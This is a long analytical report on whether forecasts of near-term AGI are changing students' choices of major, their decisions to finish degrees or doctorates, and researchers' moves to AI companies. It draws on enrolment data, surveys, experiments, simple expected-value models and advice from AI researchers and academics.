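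The starting year also affects the results, because computer science grew so quickly before 2025 that enrolment could fall for a year or two and still be well above its 2017 level. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also compared growth across degrees from 2024 to 2025 alone, which is closer to Goldman's approach. More exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly, but the slope was about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They used a few dozen broad groups of degrees, while Goldman used more than 180 majors, which would have made a real pattern harder for them to detect. The two sets of results are compatible and differ less than the headlines suggest.

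Neither analysis supports the idea that students are leaving technical subjects in general. By autumn 2025, nearly 80,000 students had enrolled in data science and data analytics, and numbers were rising quickly, even though Goldman ranks the closely related fields of statistics and decision sciences among the majors at greatest risk. Some of the growth probably comes from new courses and new names for old ones, because the federal classification of subjects only added data science in 2020.

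Students may also be moving between computing fields. The Computing Research Association found that new bachelor's majors rose 1.2% across all the computing fields it surveys, in the same year that new computer science majors fell 12.9%. The two figures cover different sets of departments, so the difference between them doesn't show how many students moved.

### What students say

Lumina Foundation and Gallup surveyed US college students in October 2025. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42% of bachelor's students and 56% of associate degree students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Among bachelor's students, 13% had given it a great deal of thought. In the same survey, 16% of students said AI had already led them to change their field of study.

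That 16% is hard to reconcile with the enrolment data if it means that students left computing. The United States has about 16.2 million undergraduates, and 16% of them would be 2.6 million people, but computing enrolment at four-year institutions fell by about 53,000 in autumn 2025. Most of the reported changes must have been between other subjects or cancelled each other out, or else students named AI as one reason among several. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also point out that the students did not say which way AI had influenced their choice. Some may have moved towards AI.

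GZERO Media (2026) reports that students in technology and vocational programmes were the most likely to reconsider their studies, and those in healthcare and natural sciences the least. Technology students know more about what AI can do, which could make them more worried or more eager to study it. The result for vocational students is harder to explain, since many people regard the trades as relatively safe from AI.

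Individual cases show that some students reason this way. *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes a student who started a degree in business analytics because she thought its specialist skills would help her find a good job. Two years later she moved to marketing to make her career "AI-proof". The field she left resembles the quantitative business subjects that Goldman ranks as riskiest.

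An older survey, *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), asked about both timelines and study choices. In April 2024, students at Harvard sent the questionnaire to all the university's undergraduates and analysed 273 of the 326 responses after removing people who failed a reading check. AI had influenced the course choices of 20% and changed how 55% thought about their careers. About 45% worried that AI would harm their career plans. This share was similar across almost all the careers students had in mind, and students have little reason to change subject if they worry equally about every career.

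About 40% of the Harvard students expected AI to be more capable than people in almost all respects within 30 years. Among those who had taken a class on AI, about half did. Students with shorter timelines were therefore more likely to have studied AI, the opposite of what we would see if they were avoiding the field. Taking a class may have changed students' expectations, or students who already expected rapid progress may have chosen to take one. The survey was small, and computer science students were more likely than others to answer it.

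For the Dutch study *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried*, Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 schools, colleges and universities. They asked the high-school students, who had not yet chosen a degree, whether the rise of generative AI had changed their minds about studying computer science or a related subject. Of the 80 who answered, 79% said it had no influence, 11% said it had a positive one and 10% a negative one. More than a quarter (27.5%) had considered computing and then dropped the idea, so most of them must have had other reasons.

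These pupils had already chosen an optional computing course, so the survey would have missed anyone whom AI had put off earlier. It also took place in early 2025, before the sharpest US declines. A Dutch university student in the same study called computer science "a risky field" but was still studying it.

### An experiment with forecast dates

None of these surveys can separate the effect of a forecast from the effects of everything else a student knows. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, two political scientists, came closer by assigning forecasts at random. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults in four groups. Three groups read a short passage in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this kind of AI would arrive in 2026, another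 in 2030, and the third in 2060. The control group received no date.

All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount, and that their policy views hardly changed. Menon and Zhang found modestly more worry about unemployment in the three forecast groups combined than in the control group, but only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the 2060 forecast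 caused more worry about job losses within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did.

According to UC Merced's summary, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious, but that does not fit well with these results. It is safer to conclude that reading a passage about experts expecting automation raised worry a little, and that the date in it made no clear difference. With about 610 people per group (if the groups were equal), a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question would usually not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a small effect of the date.

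Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the 2026 forecast hard to believe, which was reasonable at the time. Five months earlier, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had given, in aggregate, a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. A respondent who expected AI to automate their job in 2050, and who gave the new forecast only 5% of the weight in a revised estimate, would move that date little more than a year earlier. The control group had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the other groups probably learned little new from the passage.

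People had even less reason to change their policy views. Support for a universal basic income depends on what people think about taxes, work and government, and they can accept a short AI timeline without changing their minds about any of those. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which concerns how people's sense of time shapes their judgement of risk, to test whether a nearer threat would feel more urgent. They did not test whether a more credible forecaster would have more effect.

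The experiment is only loosely relevant to students. Many of the respondents had settled careers and could do little with the information, whereas a first-year student can change subject fairly easily. Menon and Zhang measured attitudes and did not ask what anyone would study. Short-timeline forecasts are also easier to believe in late 2026 than they were in March 2024, so the same passage might have a larger effect now.

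### Which facts change a choice of major

Other experiments have given students facts about majors and measured whether their plans changed. For *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice* (2022), Ersoy and Speer recruited first-year students at Loyola Marymount University, a selective private university in Los Angeles, in October 2021. The students estimated their probability of graduating in each of eight groups of majors, with the estimates adding up to 100%. They then saw seven sets of facts in random order, about topics such as employment and earnings, course difficulty, and how many of the students and teachers were women. They gave new estimates after each set, so Ersoy and Speer could compare how different facts affected the same person.

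By the end, 55% of students had changed their probabilities. The set of information on employment and earnings had the largest effect. Students moved towards majors whose graduates were more likely to have a job right after college than the students had thought, but information about earnings ten years after graduation had no effect. Other experiments have found that earnings can change students' plans, so this result may not hold everywhere.

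Students had also greatly underestimated how many graduates found work. Those who already think their chances are poor may take bad news about AI's effect on graduate hiring as confirmation, whether or not it applies to their own university.

The experiment's closest equivalent to a long-range forecast was the share of graduates in full-time work ten years later. A higher share than expected made students less inclined to choose a major, an odd result that came mainly from women. This result gives little reason to think that distant job prospects attract students as immediate ones do. The experiment took about an hour at one university and recorded only intentions.

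Women also moved away from majors whose courses were harder than they had expected, and men moved towards majors with more female students. Computer science courses have a reputation for being hard and enrol mostly men, so some students would avoid them even if AI did not exist.

A much larger trial, *Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026), will directly test how information about AI affects students' choices. The researchers registered it in April 2026 and plan to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university. Half will explore a chart that ranks occupations by exposure to generative AI and talk to a chatbot about AI's effect on different jobs. The other half will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and use an ordinary careers chatbot. The researchers will link students' answers to university records and later employment to compare their stated plans with the degrees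 and jobs that follow.

The registry lists the trial as still in development, with no results and an end date of 2036. The trial tests how students respond to information about AI's current effects on jobs. If they change their plans, that will show that this kind of information matters, but not how they would respond to a forecast of AGI by 2030.

### The job market that students can already see

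If students choose fields by their chance of getting a job straight after college, they have had good reason to reconsider since 2023. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared the two most exposed fifths with the rest.

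Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others, up from 15% fewer in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs more often than before. Base pay did not show a similar gap. Students who looked only at salaries might therefore miss the problem, but they would hear about unanswered applications if they knew last year's graduates. Students in Ersoy and Speer's experiment responded to this kind of news about employment.

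AI may not be the cause of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations, some of which began before ChatGPT. The divergence is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, in a slightly different sample, that young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9.1 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Weak hiring of graduates in general might therefore explain part of the gap. But AI could also be why employers are hiring fewer graduates, in which case controlling for education hides some of its effect.

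But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing jobs and technology companies. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks in their place, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are describing these patterns, and they warn against reading them as an estimate of AI's effect.

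The record number of new computer science graduates would have made the job market more crowded even if employers had hired as many people as before. A crowded market can then deter new students whether or not they worry about AI, a pattern known as a cobweb cycle. At Princeton, computer science has dropped from the most popular engineering major to fourth, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*. Rusinkiewicz, a computer science professor there, said that much of the earlier growth came from a belief that the degree almost guaranteed a job in technology. If so, graduates' trouble finding jobs would be enough to reverse that growth. The three majors that overtook computer science include electrical and computer engineering, and operations research and financial engineering, which are odd choices for students trying to avoid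 AI.

The timing also suggests that students are responding to the job market they can see rather than to AGI forecasts. The hiring gap opened after 2022, and Goldman found no movement away from risky majors until 2024–25. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the bank, said such shifts have usually taken a few years, because students first have to see how graduates fare and can't easily change major late in a degree. He thinks this one may be happening faster because AI is in the news so much. However, prominent forecasts also moved to earlier dates for AGI over the same years, so timing alone can't rule out their influence.

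Forecasts may mainly affect how students interpret a weak job market. A student who blames job losses on high interest rates can enrol anyway and expect hiring to recover within four years. One who sees the same losses as the first sign of AI replacing programmers will expect the market to be worse by graduation and choose another field.

Computer science cannot show whether forecasts alone drive students away, because its graduates were already struggling to find work when students began to leave. A better test would be a field that forecasters expect AI to take over soon but whose graduates still find work easily.

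## Whether to finish a degree or start work now

Students who avoid programming because of AI mostly want to protect their own income, but some students also want to influence how AI turns out, for instance by helping to prevent dangerous systems. A degree gives these students career capital, meaning skills, credentials and contacts that make later work more effective. But if AGI arrives before they graduate or soon after, they will have little time to use what they gained. If they leave early, they can start sooner, but they will know less and fewer employers will hire them.

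### Comparing plans across arrival dates

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a student has to judge each plan across all the dates they think possible. The value of a plan is

V = Σ p(t) × L(t) × A(t), summed over every possible arrival year t.

p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t. L(t) is leverage, the difference one unit of work makes if AGI arrives that year. A(t) is the amount of useful work the plan would produce by then. A likely date can add little to the total, either because work makes no difference if AGI arrives then or because the plan has produced nothing by that date. The formula ignores work done after AGI arrives, which is reasonable if AI does nearly all useful work from then on, but less so if people still help steer it.

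One first-year university student published a simple version of this calculation with made-up numbers. The student can "sprint" by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to safety research as soon as possible, or "invest" by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field grow. The student scores the impact of each option by combining leverage with the amount of work done. If timelines are short, sprinting achieves 5 units of impact and investing achieves none, because everything changes before the preparation is of use. If timelines are medium, sprinting achieves 2 units and investing achieves 50.

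If the two scenarios are equally likely, sprinting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 and investing is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. To find where the two paths tie, let q be the probability of short timelines:

5q + 2(1 − q) = 50(1 − q)

This simplifies to 5q = 48(1 − q), so q = 48/53, or 90.6%. A student who thinks short timelines are 80% likely should still stay at university, because investing is worth 10 and sprinting is worth 4.4.

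Modest changes to the numbers move the threshold a long way:

| Version of the example | Sprint (short / medium) | Invest (short / medium) | Probability of short timelines at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 91% |
| Work under short timelines counts three times as much | 15 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 76% |
| Sprinter learns nearly as much on the job | 5 / 40 | 0 / 50 | 67% |
| Investing achieves much less | 5 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 62% |
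| Investing achieves much less, and work under short timelines counts three times as much | 15 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 35% |

The original example assumes that under medium timelines an investor achieves 25 times as much as a sprinter. That assumption is hard to defend as a description of most people, because someone who starts work early also learns, and can go back to university if AGI has not arrived after a few years.

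Some aspiring safety researchers reason that they would have no impact if AGI came soon, so they may as well do a doctorate. If starting work now really would achieve nothing under short timelines, the doctorate is the better choice however likely those timelines are. But these students may be considering only research. Policy work or public outreach might take less training, and someone who has never tried either has little basis for assuming it would have no impact.

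### Whether work matters more if AGI comes soon

The usual argument for concentrating on short timelines is that they are neglected. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on preventing harm from it, so each person's work will matter more. People preparing for short timelines also know more about the conditions they will face, because AGI that arrives soon would probably come from one of today's leading companies and use methods like today's. Someone preparing for AGI in 2045 has to guess which companies and methods will produce it.

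Plans that assume early AGI are also easier to revise. A student who leaves university in 2026 can change course if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, while one who planned for 2040 cannot recover the lost time if it arrives in 2028. A commenter in the discussion of *broad timelines* adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to stay useful if timelines turn out longer, and that the reverse is less true in practice.

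But most people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Some projects, such as international agreements, may also need many steps in sequence. If everyone postpones long projects until they are sure AGI is far away, they may start too late.

Two students with the same AI timelines can reasonably make opposite decisions about their degrees if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that effort does the most good when the outcome is in real doubt, and little when success or failure is almost certain. In a standard (logistic) model, a small extra effort has an effect proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that things go well. An optimist might put p at 70% under short timelines and 95% under long ones. Extra work would then do about 4.4 times as much good under short timelines (0.21 against 0.0475), which favours starting work now.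 A pessimist who puts p at 5% under short timelines and 30% under long ones gets the same ratio in favour of long timelines, which favours finishing the degree.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, quantifies some of these considerations. It compares three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate their research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean the whole expected impact of a strategy in a scenario, which is broader than the meaning in the formula above.

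Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to reduce the chance that AI systems take control from people. The other is to make the future better if no such takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of the first kind of work is

reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover.

Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in scenarios where people would use their freedom well. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The 2035 future would also be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because China and other authoritarian states would have more influence by 2045. These political judgements are contestable, and the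 ranking of the scenarios depends on them.

If the estimates are right, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, and suggests that they concentrate on short timelines. It suggests that funders concentrate on longer ones, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars within two years. Work to improve a future without takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is more than ten years away.

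The growth of the field gives students reasons both to finish a degree and to start work now. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many AI safety researchers, has grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought. After eight years at those rates, it would be between 2.1 and 6.0 times its current size. A student who starts work in 2035 would have more colleagues, money and earlier research to draw on. But if each doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, one extra person would then make between a half and a sixth as much difference as today.

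Most students lack the experience of Forethought's researchers. In the formula, leverage may be high if AGI arrives in 2027, but a second-year undergraduate can do little useful work by then. The end of 2027 is only about 13 months away, so a student who left university this month would spend much of the remaining time finding a job and learning to do it. The case for leaving is stronger if AGI arrives around 2029 to 2032. By then, someone who starts work now could have several years of experience, while someone who starts a doctorate now would have just finished or still be working on it.

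### How much a doctorate has to add

Career advisers have argued that timelines should influence the choice to do a doctorate less than they often do. A forecast with a median about five years away can still leave a 45% chance that AGI takes more than six, but people tend to treat the median as the predicted date. On that forecast, a doctorate that delayed all useful work by six years would keep 45% of the value of starting immediately, so it would be worth doing if it made the person more than about 2.2 times (1/0.45) as effective afterwards.

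A doctorate is easier to justify than it may seem because doctoral students do research. In the United States, they may spend the first year or two mainly on classes, but after that a doctorate resembles a junior research job. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of his doctorate when he published an influential paper on detecting which statements a language model represents as true.

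A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI has a constant annual chance of arriving, leverage is the same whenever it arrives, and work stops counting at that point. A person who takes a job now produces 1 unit of useful work a year. A doctoral student produces f units a year for five years and m units a year after graduating. If s is the probability that AGI has not arrived after five years, the doctorate breaks even when

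f(1 − s) + ms = 1, so m = (1 − f(1 − s)) / s.

The table shows how productive a graduate has to be, compared with someone of the same ability who went straight to work.

| Years until AGI is 50% likely | No useful work during the doctorate | Half as much as in a job | 80% as much as in a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 15 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |

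If a student does half as much useful research during a degree as they would in a job, and their median AI timeline is 15 years, the degree has to make them 13% more productive afterwards to be worth finishing. With a median of seven years, it has to make them 32% more productive, and with a median of three years, more than twice as productive. A supportive supervisor or a well-chosen topic could easily make a bigger difference than the one between 13% and 32%, so personal fit should probably matter more than whether the median is seven years or 15. The advice to pay little attention to timelines was therefore sounder when forecasts were longer.

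The case for a shorter course depends less on AI timelines. A two-year master's degree that produces no useful work but makes a person 40% more productive afterward breaks even when the median estimate for AGI is 4.1 years away. If a person's work has more impact when AGI comes early, all of these break-even points rise.

Critics of the argument from fit accept that it holds for many individuals but say it can mislead a whole field. They argue that shorter timelines raise the level of fit needed to justify a doctorate, so fewer people should start one. This does not affect students who expect a very large or very small benefit, but it can change the decision for those near the threshold, who are the most likely to ask for advice. If advisers tell all of them that timelines hardly matter, too many will enrol.

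The formula also counts a year of academic research as equal to a year of research elsewhere. That is less likely to be true if timelines are short. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics have less access to the most advanced models built with those methods. A doctoral student's supervisor may also want them to work on something with little bearing on safety. That could still be good training, but the student would have less time to apply it if timelines are short.

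Many research posts do not require a doctorate, but some effectively do. Someone who skips the doctorate will have a different career from the one those posts offer, and it may be better or worse for them whatever happens with AI. Students can apply for jobs and doctoral places in the same year and decide once they have their offers. They might also learn whether research suits them from an internship or a short training fellowship before committing to five years. A doctorate is easier to justify if the student can leave partway through should AGI look close.

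### Advice from AI companies and universities

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic who helped invent the diffusion models behind many image generators, has been giving a talk to young scientists about these decisions since at least August 2025. In April he gave it as *Advice for a (young) investigator* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) at a workshop on science after AGI. He spoke again in June at a Stanford conference on physics and AI, and the Chinese technology site Huxiu published an edited transcript, *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026).

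A conversation with a doctoral student prompted Sohl-Dickstein's talk *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025). The student thought AGI might be three years away, but a few minutes later described plans to finish the doctorate, do a postdoc and apply for university posts. In the version given at MIT, Sohl-Dickstein urged people not to believe a forecast "over beers" and then ignore it when planning their lives.

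The student's plan is more consistent with a short timeline than it sounds. If "three years" meant a 50% chance of AGI within three years, at a constant annual risk, the chance that AGI would not have arrived was 63% after two years, when the student expected to finish, and about 31% after a further three years as a postdoc. It can be sensible to include a plan that works in nearly a third of cases. Sohl-Dickstein's criticism applies if the student had no plan for the other two-thirds. The anecdote also shows that people can believe in a short timeline, and say so freely, without changing their careers.

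Sohl-Dickstein gives another reason to reconsider the standard academic path. People often accept a less exciting career because it seems safer, but it offers less safety if AI may disrupt every career, so he advises students to pursue what they most want to do. Whether he is right depends on how AI disrupts careers. For example, a safe path with a 90% chance of a payoff of 1 has an expected value of 0.90, and an exciting path with a 50% chance of a payoff of 1.5 has an expected value of 0.75. If AI limits everyone's chance of success to at most 50%, the safe path falls to 0.50 and the exciting one stays at 0.75. But if AI ruins half of all careers at random, they fall to 0.45 and 0.375, and the safe path is still better. The argument is strongest against paths that are safe only because they are slow, such as the long route to a permanent university post, since AI has more time to disrupt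 them.

Sohl-Dickstein also warned that a student might spend two years on a problem that a newer model could then solve in days. He recommended targeted projects in fairly large teams, which move faster, and research that becomes more useful as AI improves. This advice discourages open-ended exploration, a consequence he called "horrifying" but probably right. In the June version of the talk, he also recommended using AI for science, studying AI models, and working on AI safety.

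Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students in AI at MIT, agrees with Sohl-Dickstein that people who expect AGI have good reason to seek short-term impact. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he draws a more encouraging conclusion from this point. Someone working on cancer diagnosis can save lives before AI cures cancer, and that period may last ten times as long as forecast. Next year's AI may also depend on research that people do this year, so a project is not worthless just because it is later overtaken.

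Isola and Sohl-Dickstein disagree more about how long human expertise will matter. Isola expects that mastering a subject will take roughly as many hours as before, even with AI's help, and that society will want experts who understand each part of a problem even if machines become smarter than they are. If he is right, a five-year doctorate keeps much of its value. In Huxiu's transcript, Sohl-Dickstein predicts a period when people who direct teams of AI agents can do in a week what once took years, followed by one in which human thinking adds much less. A student who believes this would want to be skilled before the first period ends. At MIT he had also predicted that demand for the best few per cent of workers would become extreme, then fall to almost nothing. If so, exceptional students would have the most reason to hurry.

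Isola also thinks a doctorate suits a changing world, because a doctoral student's job is to work at the edge of knowledge, and they can change direction as that edge moves. Students with flexible supervisors and funding can do this more easily than those whose grants tie them to a project. Isola and Sohl-Dickstein both tell students that they have great leverage. Isola says it comes from publishing work openly instead of doing it in secret at a company, while Sohl-Dickstein says it comes from acting early, since small choices about a technology can set its course for decades. A student could act on both ideas by doing open research now, which a doctorate allows.

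Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create its o1 reasoning model, was much blunter in November 2026 on Sequoia Capital's AI podcast, *Training Data*. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, he said that promising students should leave university and join AI companies now, and called this his most controversial opinion. He had hired people who left university without completing their final undergraduate year, and said they had performed exceptionally well. Brown has a doctorate, but pointed out that he earned it before the current boom.

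Brown's experience is weak evidence about what most students should do. He hired people he already thought were exceptional, and they might have done as well or better a year later with a degree. His examples would not include students who left university hoping for such a job and never got one. The advice makes most sense for someone who already has an offer they can't defer. Brown also acknowledged that AI research still depends on human experts for some tasks, which gives students some reason to develop that expertise.

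Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise suggested at a networking event for technology interns that university takes too long (TechSpot, 2026). Altman himself left Stanford in 2005 to start a company. The Next Web (2026) observed that his outlook may be liberating for a founder but alarming for an intern, who may be training for a job that will not need filling. In February, Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and now runs his own AI company, made a similar case against doctorates, warning that students could throw away years of their lives while the technology moves on (Fore, 2026).

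Sohl-Dickstein, Brown and Altman work for companies that recruit technically talented students, and Tarifi also runs an AI business. Their companies may gain if students leave sooner. The advice may still be right, and insiders may be better informed. Sohl-Dickstein's advice serves his employer less directly than Brown's because it stops short of telling students to drop out. Professors have the opposite interest, because universities need students and rely on doctoral students for much of their research.

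Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, is enthusiastic about AI coding tools but still argues for a full education. In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026), he notes that the people who enjoy these tools most often have decades of experience. They know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. He tells students who want to do cognitive work that the purpose of college is "to emerge as close to middle-aged as possible" in their thinking, which takes long practice. Sohl-Dickstein would agree with some of this. He uses Anthropic's Claude for nearly all his code, but in June he still found its research judgement clearly lacking. He also tells students not to let AI write their first drafts, because writing is how they work out what they think.

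Other academics question the premise that students need to hurry. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a major machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended treating AI as a "normal technology" unless there is a sudden break in its development. He was not very worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. For a student who shares this view, p(t) in the planning formula is small for the next few years, and the ordinary reasons for finishing a degree apply. The faster forecasts that followed METR's report in November count against his view, although they came after the talk.

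Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argues that as AI companies draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. A student choosing between a company job and a doctorate might reasonably count this in the doctorate's favor, because independent experts could become scarcer, and each one more useful, as more students leave for companies.

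### Students who left because of AGI

The best-documented case is Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells her 2025 interview with *Forbes*. Blair said she was worried she might not live to graduate, and thought AGI would lead to human extinction in most scenarios. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

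Blair gave her beliefs about AGI as her reason for leaving MIT, which is more direct evidence than any enrolment figure. But the date she expected AGI to arrive was only part of her reasoning, since someone who expected it just as soon but thought it would be harmless would not have shared her fear. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who were interested in making AI safe and was apparently disappointed, so she might have been more willing to leave than a student who had found them.

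The same report quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alum who had been involved in the university's AI safety club. Jurković thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six, and said that each year at college was "one year subtracted from your short career". On those figures, three more years of college would take up at least half of a student's remaining working life. Landymore presents Jurković as sympathetic to leaving but not as someone who had left, so the quote is evidence that this reasoning had reached Harvard, not a second example of a student leaving.

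The people Brown hired also left university early, but Radar Digital's account doesn't give their number or their reasons. They may have left because they had short timelines, or because a famous company made them an attractive offer. Landymore mentions that many students are dropping out to join AI start-ups, which they could do without holding any belief about AGI.

Such cases cannot show how often a short timeline leads someone to leave, because journalists have little reason to interview students who fear AGI but stay enrolled. Calculating a rate requires the number of students who hold the belief as well as the number who leave because of it. Two such departures would be a rate of 0.2% if 1,000 students at a university expected AGI within five years, but 20% if only ten did. Estimating the belief's effect also requires the departure rate among similar students with longer timelines,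 since some of them leave too.

There appear to be no public figures for 2026 on applications to AI or mathematics doctorates, or on withdrawals from them, that would help settle the matter. Total graduate enrolment is a poor substitute because it also depends on visas and funding. Even a good count of withdrawals would mix people who left for an AI company with those who were unhappy or ran out of money, unless universities also recorded why students left and where they went.

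Mathematics would be a particularly informative comparison because its students have seen AI do the kind of work they are training for. In the months before Sohl-Dickstein's June talk, AI began solving some of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. If belief in short timelines were driving people out of doctorates, withdrawals and declined offers in mathematics should have risen after those results, especially among students who followed them closely. A fall in applications alone would be harder to interpret, since some potential applicants might no longer have expected AGI to leave them time for a career in mathematics, while others might have thought the remaining problems less fun.

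## How pay gaps and fear of losing future earnings draw researchers to AI companies

Technology companies paid AI researchers far more than universities did long before forecasts of AGI within a few years became common, so researchers have a strong financial reason to join them whatever they believe about timelines. Believing in short timelines could strengthen that reason, because people who expect paid work to end soon think they have fewer years to save.

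### How large the pay gap is

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow the earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing.

| Annual earnings, in 2015 dollars | Universities | Industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 | 1.7 |
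| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 | 1.5 |
| Start of the top 1%, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 | 2.0 |
| Start of the top 1%, 2021 | $392,000 | $1,940,000 | 4.9 |

The gap at the top grew fivefold in 20 years, from about $0.3 million to $1.5 million, but few researchers are paid at that level. The averages better reflect what most researchers face, but they include doctoral students on low university pay and so overstate what a professor would gain by leaving. Akcigit and colleagues therefore also compared academics who left for industry with similar academics who moved to another university. Those who left for industry earned 63% more, while the equivalent gain among scientists in all fields was 23%.

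These records end before ChatGPT and the competition for hires that followed. They include income from vested shares and exercised options but not later gains in a company's share price, which can be large at a fast-growing start-up. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, so a non-profit safety group counts the same as Google. The 63% figure is therefore a poor measure of the pay a safety researcher gives up by choosing a non-profit over an AI company. Non-profits and governments cannot offer shares, which probably makes their pay gap with AI companies wide. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, although agencies can pay some specialists more.

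The huge offers reported in 2025 went to a few people. Meta set up a new AI division that June and recruited from its rivals. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a *Wired* report of packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesperson called such statements false and said the press had misrepresented the company's pay. Sam Altman had said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was the total package for some new hires, and that only a small number of leadership roles came with such high pay. Much of a package like this is stock, which employees may forfeit if they leave early.

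Even offers this large are sometimes refused. Andrew Tulloch, who co-founded the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. OpenAI's response is a better guide to pay for less famous staff. It sped up share vesting for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Its stock-based pay had already reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than its revenue that year.

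### Who leaves universities

In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to industry and 41.6% to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia, according to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*. The shift is smaller across computer science as a whole. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks 150,000 people worldwide who have published computer science papers. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six big technology firms rose from 5% to 11%.

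*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) tracked researchers through OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, especially to major technology firms. According to model results reported in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), top-cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times as likely as ten-year veterans with average citations to leave for industry in the next year.

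Accounts of the data differ. Schneier and Sanders mention nearly seven million papers, while *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on scientific progress, gives a figure of 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021.

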